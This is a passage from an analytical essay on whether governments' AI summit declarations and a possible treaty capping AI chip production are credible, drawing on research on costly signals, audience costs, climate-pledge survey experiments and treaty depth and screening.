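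A government's signature on an enforceable chip treaty might therefore reveal little about whether it would have been willing to limit production without the penalties. This may not matter to anyone who mainly wants chip production to stay below a ceiling. But when a non-binding declaration fails to distinguish willing from unwilling governments, it also leaves the unwilling ones free to do as they like.

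A penalty has to remain a deterrent over time. Patell and Guest point out that a sum that looks enormous today might be trivial to a country that AI has made far richer, and that a dominant country might no longer care about its reputation. A chip cap is a less extreme case, because new factories take years to build and the other producers could expand output if one broke the agreement. The penalty could probably be much smaller than one meant to restrain a country with overwhelming power, at least while the cap kept any member from gaining such power.

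Governments also change, so in the model, an adversary that believes in a state's restraint today must still consider the chance that the state will become aggressive later. It holds back only if that chance is no greater than its loss from conflict divided by its loss from domination. If it would lose 10 from conflict and 50 from domination, it will accept at most a one in five chance. A chip producer would face a similar calculation when deciding whether to close factories based on another government's promise. If that government faces an election next year, the current minister's sincerity may provide little assurance.

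*Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, 2025) summarises Andrew Kydd's 2000 argument that states can earn trust through costly gestures when trustworthy states are more prepared to take risks for peace. The gesture has to put at risk what an untrustworthy state wants. A chip-producing country, for example, might halt one production line before the others have agreed to anything. A willing government would lose some sales but might start a round of mutual cuts. An unwilling government hoping to pull ahead would give up part of its lead, so it would lose more by making the gesture.

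Gyarmathy and Lukyanov find that even a useful reassurance may only partly separate peaceful states from hostile ones. They model two groups whose members play an assurance game in which one side can first send a costly message. If the message costs too little, hostile groups copy it, and if it costs too much, nobody sends it. Between those extremes, peaceful groups sometimes send it after an alarming experience, and hostile groups copy it just often enough to leave the receiver barely persuaded. With the assurance payoffs used earlier, the receiver needs to be seven-eighths sure that the other side will cooperate. In the first section's example, 20 of the 100 governments were willing. If all 20 sent such a message, about three of the 80 unwilling governments could copy it before receivers stopped responding.

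Publicity raises the stakes in their model. When other people learn of a successful reassurance, they may trust each other from then on, but a public failure can lead to lasting distrust. Private messages reduce the risk of conflict without creating a public record. Governments that are unsure of each other might therefore do better to explore a chip cap privately before announcing it at a summit, where a visible collapse could spoil later attempts.

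### Acts that might accompany a signature

A government can do several things besides signing a declaration, and some would be better evidence than others of whether it is ready to accept a chip cap.

| Act | Main mechanism | Extra cost to an unwilling government |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting a summit | Sunk cost | Little or none |
| Funding a public AI institute | Sunk cost, then instalments | Small |
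| Passing a law that limits chip output | Tied hands | Lost production, or a public fight to repeal the law |
| Opening chip factories to inspection | Instalments and tied hands | The risk that inspectors catch it cheating |
| Placing chips in another country as security | Reducible cost | The loss of the chips if it breaks its word |

Hosting an AI summit is good evidence that a government wants a role in AI diplomacy, but it doesn't reliably show that the government would limit AI. Although a summit is expensive, the host gains prestige and influence over the agenda, whatever it thinks about limits. Britain, for instance, hosted the first AI summit but declined to sign the declaration at the third.

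AI safety institutes need money every year, so continued funding shows a more lasting interest than a single event does. But a government unwilling to keep its summit commitments may still fund an institute because it wants reliable AI and a well-informed civil service. Patell and Guest argue that spending on research to ensure that AI models follow their specifications has little value as a signal if developers and governments would have paid for the work anyway. An observer should therefore look at how far a budget exceeds what the government would have spent for its own purposes, which is hard to estimate.

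A law constrains a government more, because repealing it takes time and gives opponents a chance to object, but how much more depends on its wording. Patell and Guest discuss an American bill that would have required consultation with Congress before a "significant armed conflict", which it defined as combat involving members of the armed forces for more than a week. A sudden attack by AI-designed weapons might fall outside that definition, since it could last less than a week and involve no soldiers. A chip law with a badly chosen performance threshold would have a similar loophole, since firms could sell larger numbers of slightly weaker processors.

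A legislature could also pass a cap that takes effect only once the other main producers have adopted theirs. A willing government would give up little by doing this, because it wants that outcome. An unwilling government would risk having the cap take effect. The signal would be weak if everyone thought the other producers were unlikely to adopt caps, and stronger as more of them passed similar laws.

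Laws can make signals credible in another way. Sawada and colleagues show that a state can convey its resolve at low cost if it commits in advance to what it will do in each circumstance, before it knows how much it will care about the dispute. The signal no longer has to be costly because the commitment prevents an unresolved state from imitating a resolved one. When the state is likely to turn out resolved, the least costly rule reverses the usual signal by requiring a small costly action if the state is unresolved and no action if it is resolved. They cite the American system of military alert levels as a partial precedent.

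A chip law might use the same idea by requiring a government to notify the other producers whenever it approved output above a stated level, so that receiving no notice would reassure them. The rule would need courts or agencies that could make a reluctant government send the notice.

The United States and China have recently agreed to something much less demanding. After Xi Jinping visited the White House in September 2026, the American side announced a regular dialogue on what it calls "super intelligence" and a channel for reporting incidents. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classifies these as confidence-building measures, meaning voluntary steps that make rivals less opaque to each other. They include no enforcement or verification and do not restrain either country's AI development. Setting up the channel is about as easy for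 an unwilling government as for a willing one, so its existence is little evidence of which type either government is. Their use of it could be better evidence, because a government that promptly reported an embarrassing incident would be disclosing information that a more secretive one would want to withhold.

Inspection comes closest to meeting Spence's condition. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that governments should be able to check each other's compliance rather than rely on goodwill, because some may see a strategic advantage in cheating. Suppose any government that lets inspectors into its chip factories loses 6 units of value, mainly by exposing trade secrets, and one that plans to cheat expects to lose another 9 from being caught. If trust is worth 10, a government that plans to comply accepts inspection, and one that plans to cheat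 refuses because it expects to lose 15 in total. The inspectors' findings also provide direct evidence of what the factories are making.

This no longer works if exposing secrets does too much harm. If that harm were 11 instead of 6, even a willing government would refuse, so others could not infer its intentions from the refusal. According to *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), the political scientists Coe and Vaynman argue that this tension between showing compliance and protecting sensitive information is a primary reason arms control treaties fail. Chipmakers guard their production methods closely, so inspectors might have to count finished wafers without seeing how the factory makes them.

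Inspection is also less informative if a government can choose what to show. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that looking only at public AI products would miss systems that their operators keep hidden. Similarly, a government that didn't want to comply could open its declared chip factories to inspectors and build another in secret, although a factory for advanced chips is hard to hide and needs equipment from very few suppliers.

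The most unusual proposal is to hand over something valuable as security. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep a large number of AI chips in a country it has little control over and use them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. Patell and Guest regard this as speculative and far outside normal security policy, and note that a powerful state might take the chips back by force. If the promise were a cap on chip production, the security would also lose value when the government broke the cap, because it would be making new chips to replace the ones it had forfeited.

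## Audience costs: who would punish a broken declaration

A government that ties its hands relies on somebody to penalise it if it breaks its word. A court or the other parties might do this for a treaty, but a non-binding declaration needs an audience, such as voters, senior members of the ruling party or other governments, that dislikes the breach and can punish leaders for it. Political scientists call this penalty an *audience cost*.

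James Fearon formalized the idea in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994). In his model of a crisis, two leaders can each attack, escalate or give in at any point. A leader who gives in loses the disputed prize and incurs an audience cost, which grows the longer the public confrontation lasts. After enough escalation, the leader would rather fight than give in. Leaders who don't intend to fight therefore have a reason to give in early, so continuing to escalate reveals some resolve.

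Slantchev (2012), in *Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences*, identifies five premises in the audience-cost argument. Backing down must bring a penalty beyond the loss of the prize, the penalty must rise with escalation, and it must be able to grow large enough that the leader would prefer war to backing down. The leader must also have no other way to coerce the opponent, and the pressure must not make conceding worse for the opponent. Fearon assumed that audiences impose the penalty and worked out the consequences, so his model doesn't explain why they would impose it.

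Nobody is escalating towards war over an AI declaration, so parts of the model don't apply. But the same kind of penalty could make a promise to limit AI believable if five conditions hold:

1. The commitment is public.
2. An audience notices when the government breaks it.
3. The audience disapproves.
4. The audience can punish the people responsible.
5. Other governments know all this when they decide whether to rely on the promise.

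The summit declarations meet the first condition because governments publish them. The next three determine how large a penalty the government can expect. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a state gained 1 by racing after the other side had limited AI development. Suppose its leader would lose 3 if the public noticed the breach and punished it. If there is a one-half chance that the public notices, and then a one-half chance that it cares enough to act, the expected penalty is 3 × ½ × ½ = 0.75. This is less than the gain of 1, so the leader still does better by breaking the promise, even though the full punishment would be three times the gain.

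### Would anyone notice?

The Bletchley Declaration is so loosely worded that an audience would struggle to identify a breach.

Leaders have long used vague wording to keep their options open. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, argue that the public cannot hold a leader to a warning that leaves the trigger, timing and consequences vague. They cite a study of twentieth-century crises by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, who found no case in which a leader used a threat to create a new commitment. Leaders usually warned of unspecified "grave consequences". The Eisenhower administration, for instance, said it would respond to aggression at places and by means of its own choosing.

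Even a leader who has made a fairly clear threat can often find an excuse not to carry it out. According to Snyder and Borghard, the leader can say that the opponent's action was not the kind the threat covered, that a minor gesture such as an Olympic boycott has already fulfilled the threat, or that the real response will come later. A government accused of ignoring an AI declaration could similarly point to a safety institute it funds, announce a consultation, or say that its subsidies for new chip factories have nothing to do with AI safety.

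A numerical pledge would make a breach easier to notice. If a government promised that its firms would make no more than 400,000 AI chips next year and they made 600,000, the government could still dispute which chips count, but it would have to explain the difference.

Most voters would probably never check the figures, so meeting the condition depends on smaller groups that would. AI researchers can judge whether a government's testing of new models is serious. Campaigners can keep bringing up an old promise, as dissidents in the Soviet bloc did with the 1975 Helsinki Final Act. Under a chip cap, chipmakers might watch most closely, because a company that had cut its output would have a commercial reason to expose a foreign competitor that hadn't.

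### Would the public mind?

Researchers have tried to measure audience costs with survey experiments that describe an imaginary crisis to randomly chosen groups of people. In one version the leader stays out, and in another the leader makes a threat and then backs down. The audience cost is the difference in the leader's average approval between the two versions. *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz 2007) provided the first direct evidence of this kind and found audience costs under a wide range of conditions. Snyder and Borghard report that Tomz's respondents tended to object to the leader's inconsistency, lost credibility and general incompetence.

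Tomz's results only partly fit Fearon's model. Trager and Vavreck point out in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* (2011) that Tomz found a larger penalty for leaders who backed down once fighting had begun, but no evidence that a president could increase the penalty beforehand by displaying force. In Fearon's model, leaders must be able to raise the penalty step by step. If promises work the same way, repeating an AI pledge at successive summits may not make it much more binding.

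The measured penalty may also combine several reactions. Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, distinguish an *inconsistency cost*, the penalty for saying one thing and doing another, from a *belligerence cost*, the penalty for threatening force in the first place. Suppose 60% of people approve of a leader who stays out of a conflict and 40% approve of one who threatens force and backs down. If the threat alone lowered approval by 8 points, only 12 of the 20 points would be a penalty for inconsistency. *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs* (2019) makes a related criticism of the scenarios in earlier experiments and questions whether those experiments support the idea that voters are protecting the nation's reputation.

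An AI declaration threatens nobody, so a government that breaks one would be punished only for its inconsistency. Experiments on military threats may therefore overstate the penalty. However, *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019), a post on the blog Duck of Minerva, notes that survey respondents dislike inconsistent politicians in general, and treats this as a reason to doubt that the experiments measure concern about reputation. But a minister who broke a promise on AI would face much the same penalty whether voters cared about reputation or simply disliked inconsistency.

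A promise to limit chip production is a promise of restraint, and two experiments have tested whether the public punishes leaders who break promises of that kind. In *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory*, Levy and colleagues (2015) reasoned that if the public values consistency, it should punish a leader who promises to stay out of a conflict and then joins it, just as it punishes one who backs out of a threat. Their survey supported this. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs* (2022) repeated the experiment in the summer of 2021 and did not find the effect. Citizens still punished leaders who backed out of a threat, but they supported a leader who broke a promise to stay out as much as one who had been consistent. It is therefore uncertain whether voters punish broken promises of restraint, even when breaking one leads to war.

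Leaders can also say that circumstances have changed. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz tested this in 2009 by giving Americans scenarios in which a president failed to carry out a threat. Snyder and Borghard report that audience costs shrank dramatically when the president could cite new information that made backing down prudent. The Reagan administration had such an excuse when it dropped a threat against Nicaragua after learning that the Soviet Union was not sending MiG fighters there.

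In AI, a government that wanted to abandon a chip limit could easily find new information to cite, such as a rival's new model, an intelligence report about a hidden factory or a shortage of processors in its hospitals. Some of these reasons might be good, but voters would have trouble telling which.

### Evidence from climate pledges

The Paris climate agreement of 2015 is a closer comparison to an AI summit declaration than a military crisis is. Governments choose their own targets for cutting emissions, and the agreement sets no legal or economic penalty for missing them. *International commitments and domestic opinion* (Tingley and Tomz, 2019) tested whether such a pledge would change what Americans wanted their government to do.

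In a late 2018 survey, 2,230 American adults read about an imagined future. Some read that the United States had joined the agreement and pledged to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 25% within ten years, and others read that it had refused to join. Each person then compared pairs of policies. A 25% cut would add $32 a month to household energy costs, a 10% cut would add $10, and making no cut would add nothing.

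When the alternative was doing nothing, the pledge raised support for the 25% cut from 64% to 78%. When the alternative was the cheaper 10% cut, the pledge raised it from 36% to 65%. The effect extended beyond people who already favoured climate action. In the comparison with doing nothing, the pledge added 10 points among Democrats and 19 among Republicans. Tingley and Tomz also told some respondents that the agreement set no penalties, and this made no difference.

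The pledge had less effect when the 25% cut cost more. In a second experiment with 1,574 people, Tingley and Tomz varied that cost. At $64 a month, the pledge raised the share who preferred the 25% cut over the 10% cut from 27% to 63%. At $128, the share rose from 19% to 45%, so most people still chose the cheaper policy.

A third experiment, with 1,248 people, varied the pledge itself. The table combines its results with those of the first.

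| US pledge | Prefer a 25% cut to doing nothing | Prefer a 25% cut to a 10% cut | Prefer a 10% cut to doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 74% |
| 10% | 76% | 28% | 84% |
| 25% | 78% | 65% | 75% |
| 30% | 69% | 57% | 71% |

People seem to have judged policies against the pledge. A 10% pledge made a 10% cut look sufficient, so support for going further fell by 8 points compared with no pledge. A 30% pledge was less effective than a 25% pledge because every policy on offer would have broken it.

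These results are encouraging for anyone who thinks non-binding promises matter, but they depend on the pledge having a numerical target. Tingley and Tomz told respondents which policies would honour the pledge and which would violate it. Nobody could label most AI policies this way from the Bletchley or New Delhi texts. A declaration without a target may give voters no standard for judging policies. If voters do use it as a standard, a weak text could make them content with weak policies, as the 10% pledge did.

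In a companion study, *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance* (2022), Tingley and Tomz asked what happens when foreign countries criticise a government for falling short of a pledge. All 2,884 respondents in the main experiment read that the United States had pledged to cut emissions by 25%. Some then read that it had passed no new laws, others that its laws would cut emissions by 5% or by the full 25%. Half of all respondents also read that many countries said the United States should be ashamed of itself.

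| What the US government did | Approval without foreign criticism | Approval with foreign criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Passed no new laws | 17% | 16% |
| Cut emissions by 5% | 64% | 42% |
| Cut emissions by 25% | 73% | 70% |

Few people approved of a government doing nothing, whether or not other countries criticised it. But without foreign criticism, approval was only 9 points lower for a government that delivered a fifth of what it had promised than for one that delivered all of it. The gap was about 30 points when other countries criticised only governments that fell short.

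This pattern matters for AI because governments seldom ignore a declaration completely. They set up an institute or publish a strategy, and their citizens may well consider that good enough unless somebody tells them otherwise. Foreign critics in the experiment could contrast 5% with 25%, but critics of a government's record on AI have no comparable figures.

Tingley and Tomz also tested how a government could defend itself. When it admitted that its critics were right, apologised and promised to do more, the damage from criticism of the 5% cut fell from 22 points to 8. Telling foreigners not to meddle reduced it only to 16. A government can therefore avoid most of the damage by apologising and making another promise, at least the first time. The experiment couldn't show how often the public would accept this.

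The surveys measured approval of a policy described in a few paragraphs. Tingley and Tomz acknowledge that the effects might have been smaller if they had asked about particular politicians, whom people judge on many other matters. They also told respondents about the foreign criticism, which people who pay little attention to the news might miss. All the respondents were Americans considering a subject that American politicians have argued about for decades. Voters in Taiwan or the Netherlands might not react the same way to a broken promise about semiconductor output.

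### Do leaders pay in practice?

Historians and political scientists have had much less success finding audience costs in real crises. Snyder and Borghard reviewed crises since 1945 in which democracies threatened authoritarian states. They found no clear case in which a public opposed military action, heard its leader threaten it anyway, and then punished the leader for not following through. Such a case would have been the clearest proof of audience costs.

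Snyder and Borghard studied several crises, including some that audience cost theory should have explained easily. In the Suez crisis of 1956, a leader issued an unusually clear ultimatum and failed to carry it out, yet by their account the public did not punish him. In the Iran hostage crisis, the public did punish the American president, but a public that wanted tough action from the start may punish a leader for being weak whether or not he has made a threat. They conclude that people care much more about what a policy achieves than about whether it matches what the leader said.

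If this is right, a declaration would do little to protect a limit on AI chips. Voters who wanted the limit would object to its removal even if their government had never signed anything. Voters who thought the limit was taking away their jobs would welcome its removal, and few would complain that the government was inconsistent.

The historian Marc Trachtenberg reached a similar conclusion in 2012 after studying great-power crises between 1875 and 1962 that involved at least one democracy and were settled without war. In Slantchev's summary, Trachtenberg argues that democratic leaders generally avoid statements that would tie their hands, that their opponents ignore such statements when leaders do make them, and that other factors explain the outcomes better. For example, Britain warned Russia during the Eastern Crisis of 1877–78 that it might fight, but Trachtenberg judged that there was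 "no precise commitment" that the prime minister, Disraeli, "could be blamed for not honoring" (quoted in *Chapter 5 Audience costs (Week 7)*, a set of course notes).

Slantchev replies that the first two claims are hard to reconcile. If public commitments tie leaders' hands, opponents should take them seriously, and if they don't, leaders have no reason to avoid them. He also finds evidence for audience costs in Trachtenberg's own cases. In the Moroccan crisis of 1911, the German foreign minister, Kiderlen, stirred up nationalist feeling at home, and the government suffered heavy political damage when it settled for less than the public expected.

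Scholars disagree about how public opinion affected Britain's 1898 confrontation with France at Fashoda, on the upper Nile. The British prime minister, Lord Salisbury, published his government's uncompromising letters to the French, and public anger then made even small concessions impossible. Slantchev sees this as an audience constraining a leader. Snyder and Borghard point out that the public was already furious about the French advance, so its views explain why Salisbury took a hard line in the first place.

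Audience costs are also hard to measure by looking for punished leaders. Duck of Minerva explains that the higher the penalty a leader expects, the less likely the leader is to make an empty threat. Finding few punished leaders could therefore mean that audience costs are trivial, or that they are so high that leaders avoid incurring them. Snyder and Borghard accept that this distorts the record but note that leaders do sometimes fail to carry out threats, and that researchers can see what happens next.

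Slantchev's argument implies that governments may have kept their AI summit declarations vague because they thought breaking a precise promise would be embarrassing. If so, a government willing to publish a numerical limit would reveal more about its intentions than one that signed another general text. But the declarations may also be vague because the negotiators disagreed, or because some governments never intended to limit anything and so had no number to publish.

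### Who could do the punishing?

Voters can remove a leader, but they have to weigh a broken AI promise against taxes, schools and other issues. It also isn't obvious why they would punish a leader for abandoning a promise that no longer suits them. Smith (1998), in *International Crises and Domestic Politics*, offers one explanation. In his model, able leaders achieve better results in crises, so voters judge their leader's ability by the outcome. He finds that leaders' declarations are credible only if leaders suffer at home for failing to honour them. Voters might similarly see a failed AI pledge as a sign that the government misjudged what it could deliver. Slantchev warns, however, that it is difficult to construct a model in which leaders, rivals and voters all follow their own interests and voters still punish the leader.

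Many scholars have inferred from Fearon's work that democracies make more credible commitments than autocracies. Slantchev notes that the 1994 article offered this only as a "plausible working hypothesis", not as a result of its model. Later research has undermined the inference. Jessica Weeks argued in 2008 that autocrats also face audience costs if elites have the means and motive to act together against them, and if foreigners can see that possibility. In her statistical analysis of military disputes, democracies were no better than most autocracies at generating audience costs.

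The distinction matters for AI because China signed the Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi texts. By Weeks's reasoning, Chinese promises can have some value even without competitive elections, because senior party figures might turn against a leader who broke a promise and damaged the country as a result. But they would do so only if they wanted the promise kept. If they regarded domestic chip production as vital to national strength, they would be more likely to punish a leader for accepting a cap than for breaking one.

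Democracies have the same difficulty, because the groups that pay most attention to chip policy would lose money from a cap. TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix and ASML employ many people and have close relations with their governments. Investors and the towns around the factories would probably side with the companies. If a minister in Taipei or Seoul broke a promise to hold down output, scientists and campaigners would probably object, but the country's largest companies would be grateful. Unless a cap also had strong supporters at home, ministers would mainly be punished for keeping the promise.

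Firms that had cut production in return for cuts abroad might oppose a breach by their own government, fearing that it would start a new round of overproduction and lower prices. Their support for the limit would depend on whether foreign competitors were also keeping to it.

### Other governments as audience and judge

Fearon's theory includes penalties from foreign audiences as well as domestic ones. According to Tingley and Tomz, a government with a bad record may find it harder to attract foreign partners, and it may also lose status, which governments value for its own sake.

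People who negotiate on climate seem to believe in this sort of pressure. UC San Diego's *naming and shaming can be effective to get countries to act* reports a survey of more than 800 diplomatic and scientific experts registered for the UN climate conferences. In the survey, 77% agreed with using the Paris Agreement's transparency framework to compare countries' efforts, and 57% expected naming and shaming to have a substantial effect. These experts know the process well, but they may overrate the importance of their own work.

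The Paris Agreement gives climate diplomats pledges and reports to compare. The Bletchley Declaration created no such system, so a government that wanted to criticise another's record would have to choose its own measure. The other government could also reply that the critic's record was no better. Tingley and Tomz suggest that criticism may carry more weight when it comes from countries that have kept their own promises, although they did not test this. In a January 2021 experiment with 2,878 people, they did test whether it mattered if the critics were allies. Criticism reduced support for the American government by 13 to 19 points, with no systematic difference between allies and other countries.

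Foreign disapproval matters less to a government that has little to gain from being trusted on AI. The United States had already rejected global governance of AI in its New Delhi speech, so other countries would hardly be shocked if it ignored the declaration. The benefits of a breach might also last longer than the disapproval. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (2018) argues that a country in a military dispute may accept a large audience cost for backing down if it expects the peace that follows to last. Similarly, a state that expected extra chips to give it a lasting lead in AI might accept a few months of bad publicity.

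An audience cost also makes a promise more believable only if other governments, when they first hear the promise, know that the audience exists and expect it to act. Snyder and Borghard doubt that they do. Psychologists have found that people tend to see an opponent as more united than it is and to attribute its behaviour to its character rather than to the pressures on it. Trachtenberg makes a similar claim about the Cuban missile crisis, that Moscow had ignored information available all along, although the more sophisticated Soviet officials understood how domestic politics limited an American president.

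Under a chip agreement, each government would need to judge whether the others would face punishment at home for breaking their word. Chinese officials could study parliamentary debates, newspapers and opinion polls to judge whether a Dutch coalition could survive breaking its promise to the other producers. Dutch and American officials would find it much harder to learn whether anyone in the Chinese leadership would object to a broken promise. If such people existed but foreign governments didn't know about them, those governments would have no more reason to trust the promise.

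## Legal form, precision and depth: what a binding agreement adds

A government that breaks a treaty has broken international law as well as its word. But a treaty can be vague, and even a precise treaty may ask for nothing that its members weren't already doing. Suppose a country's firms expect to make 1 million AI chips next year, and its government can sign any of these invented texts:

| Text | Binding | Precise | Deep |
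|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration promising to produce AI chips responsibly | no | no | no |
| Declaration promising to make at most 400,000 | no | yes | yes |
| Treaty requiring appropriate measures to moderate output | yes | no | no |
| Treaty capping output at 1.2 million | yes | yes | no |
| Treaty capping output at 400,000 | yes | yes | yes |

*Depth* is how far an agreement requires a state to depart from what it would have done anyway. The cap of 1.2 million is legally binding, but the government could accept it without closing any production lines. The declaration with the figure of 400,000 creates no legal duty, yet keeping it would require the country's chipmakers to cut their output by more than half.

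### What legal force changes

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) describes international agreements on three scales. *Obligation* is how far the rules legally bind states, *precision* is how clearly they define the conduct they require, and *delegation* is how much authority states give a third party, such as a court, to interpret and apply them. The scales don't measure how demanding the rules are, and a declaration could have exactly the same content as a treaty.

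These properties combine in many ways. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water is binding and quite precise, but it gives almost no authority to anyone except the states themselves. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is also binding, but its promise to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on nuclear disarmament is very general. Agenda 21, a plan governments adopted at the 1992 Rio conference, is highly detailed but non-binding.

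Under a binding agreement, a government may not drop a commitment merely because its preferences have changed. If it breaks the commitment and injures another state, that state can demand reparation or respond with proportionate measures of its own, whereas under a non-binding text it could only complain and apply political pressure. The two governments also have to argue about the rule's wording and purpose, not just about what suits them. Abbott and colleagues leave open whether legal obligation makes much difference in practice where no court has authority, though they note that states word their agreements as if it did.

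Negotiators can also weaken an obligation while keeping the treaty form. Most arms control agreements let a party withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its "supreme interests". If a treaty capping chips had the same clause, a government could withdraw when a rival's new AI model alarmed it, which is when the cap would matter most.

Vague wording is more of a problem in international law than in domestic law, because there is seldom a court to settle the meaning and governments mostly interpret the rules for themselves. But a precise rule isn't necessarily strict. Abbott and colleagues imagine drivers who normally travel at 50 miles per hour. A "drive slowly" sign may bring them down to 40, while a speed limit of 55 won't slow them.

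National rules on AI are seldom both binding and precise. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined rules relevant to general-purpose AI in places that host no leading developer, including the EU. Only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and three-quarters of the binding instruments did not define general-purpose AI. Most definitions were in guidance and strategy documents, where a precise definition has the least effect.

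### Why a willing government might avoid a treaty

A government's choice of a non-binding text is only limited evidence that it is unwilling to commit, because willing governments also have reasons to prefer such texts. The political scientist Charles Lipson argued in 1991 that informal agreements are quicker to conclude, easier to change and less conspicuous, and that they let leaders avoid ratification at home. Shaffer and Pollack (2010) report in *Hard vs. Soft Law* that Lipson considered the phrase "binding agreement" a "misleading hyperbole" in international affairs. On this view, governments use the language of binding commitment mainly to stake their reputations, and they lose more by breaking a formal, public agreement than an informal one.

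Making an agreement binding raises the penalty for violations, which deters some of them but leaves the parties collectively worse off when others still occur. In *International Soft Law*, Guzman and Meyer (2010) point out that retaliation usually hurts both states, and that a violator's loss of reputation gives its partners nothing.

Suppose that each violation of a chip limit does 10 units of direct harm to the parties as a group. Under a non-binding pledge, the chance of a violation is 30%, and the quarrel that follows adds 2 units of harm, so the expected loss is 0.3 × 12 = 3.6. Under a treaty, the chance falls to 20%, but retaliation and damaged reputations add 12 units, so the expected loss is 0.2 × 22 = 4.4. The parties do better with the pledge, even if they all sincerely want the limit. If the treaty reduced the chance to 10%, its expected loss would be 2.2, and the parties would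 do better with the treaty.

Guzman and Meyer add that governments may want rules they can change without formal renegotiation. A performance threshold that identifies the most advanced AI chips this year could cover ordinary ones in three years. If the limit is non-binding, a major producer could stop following an outdated threshold with little penalty and prompt the others to revise it. A producer that wanted to sell more chips could do the same, so the parties have to judge which kind of departure is more likely.

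Legal form can also affect depth. Shaffer and Pollack summarise the argument that governments bargain longer and harder over binding commitments, and may promise more when they don't have to worry about enforcement. The legal scholar Kal Raustiala separates the form of an agreement from its substance. The same government might accept an ambitious pledge or a modest treaty, so an observer who looked only at whether the text was binding would misjudge that government.

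Governments sometimes keep to limits that never become law. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the SALT II treaty on strategic nuclear arms in 1979, but President Carter chose not to pursue ratification after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The Reagan administration said it would not ratify the treaty but would observe its limits as long as the Soviet Union did. Guzman and Meyer report that both countries observed them for several years. Because the treaty specified the limits, each government knew what to expect of the other.

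These arguments make the AI summit declarations' lack of legal force a less serious flaw, but they don't explain the lack of numbers. A government that feared ratification or wanted flexibility could still have offered a non-binding production figure.

### When compliance is easy

States seem to comply with most of the treaties they join, often without much threat of punishment. Some scholars concluded that enforcement matters less than clear rules and help for states that struggle to meet them. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom countered in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that compliance may be high because many treaties ask for little more than states would have done anyway. Deeper agreements give states more to gain by cheating and so need stronger penalties.

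A hypothetical country makes 1 million AI chips a year and would cut output by 10% without any agreement, because orders are falling. Each chip it cuts beyond that 10% reduces its profit by $5,000.

| Required cut | Permitted output | Extra chips given up | Lost profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900,000 | 0 | $0 |
| 12% | 880,000 | 20,000 | $100 million |
| 30% | 700,000 | 200,000 | $1 billion |
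| 60% | 400,000 | 500,000 | $2.5 billion |

The 60% requirement is five times as large as the 12% one but costs 25 times as much. Suppose the government expects a breach to cost the country $500 million in lost trade and goodwill. It will comply with any required cut up to 20%, where the lost profit reaches $500 million, and breach any requirement for a deeper one. An observer who had only seen it comply with the 12% requirement couldn't tell whether it would stop complying at 13% or at 90%.

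The same figures show why a breach isn't always a failure. Raustiala distinguishes *compliance*, behaviour that matches a rule, from *effectiveness*, a change in behaviour that the rule causes. If the agreement required a 60% cut and the country managed only 40%, it would be in breach, but it would make 300,000 fewer chips than it would without the agreement. That is 15 times the reduction that full compliance with the 12% requirement would achieve.

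Depth can also change after a government has signed. If orders recovered and firms wanted to make 1.5 million chips, a fixed ceiling of 880,000 would require them to give up 620,000. A government that kept to the ceiling then would show much more willingness to limit production than it did during the slump. This is the main reason not to dismiss shallow treaties altogether, although a government that had signed only because the ceiling was harmless might withdraw once it started to limit production.

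To measure depth, an observer has to estimate how much the country would have produced without the agreement. Governments have a motive to exaggerate this figure because doing so makes their cut look larger. For chips, an observer could check the claim against factory plans and customer orders that companies announced before negotiations began.

### Do treaties constrain states or screen them?

Treaty members may behave better than other states because the treaty has changed their conduct, or because the states that join were already inclined to behave that way. Scholars call the first effect *constraining* and the second *screening*.

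Suppose 50 of 100 states join a treaty that limits chip output. Of the members, 45 stay below the ceiling, compared with 15 of the 50 non-members. If 40 of the members would have stayed below it anyway, the treaty changed the behaviour of only five states, even though comparing the two groups suggests that it raised the share below the ceiling from 30% to 90%. Researchers can count how many members stayed below the ceiling, but they have to estimate how many would have done so without the treaty.

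Political scientists have used the rules of the International Monetary Fund to argue about what a binding agreement adds. A country that accepts Article VIII of the Fund's agreement promises not to restrict payments for trade and other current transactions without the Fund's approval. Many members put off accepting this obligation for years. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that countries that had accepted it were less likely to impose restrictions.

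In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005), Jana von Stein re-examined the evidence. Her statistical model tried to account for reasons for signing that researchers cannot observe directly, such as a government's private commitment to open payments. Once she allowed for these, the legal obligation seemed to have little effect of its own.

Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied the same year in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*. They accepted that selection was a problem but argued that a treaty can both screen and constrain, so evidence of one doesn't rule out the other. They also objected to the strong statistical assumptions in von Stein's model. When they instead compared countries that had accepted the obligation with similar countries that had not, much of the difference in behaviour remained.

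Neither method is conclusive. Matching similar countries requires fewer assumptions about the shape of the data, but it can match them only on characteristics that researchers have measured. Von Stein's approach addresses unmeasured characteristics but relies on assumptions that are hard to check. Both studies also concern a single obligation in an organisation that closely monitors its members' economies, so they provide limited evidence about a chip cap.

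Screening is the more useful effect for inferring a government's willingness. If mainly willing states joined a chip treaty, membership would be good evidence of willingness even if the treaty changed nobody's behaviour. But a treaty that capped output well above what any state planned to produce would give unwilling states no reason to stay out.

### A binding AI treaty that asks little of industry

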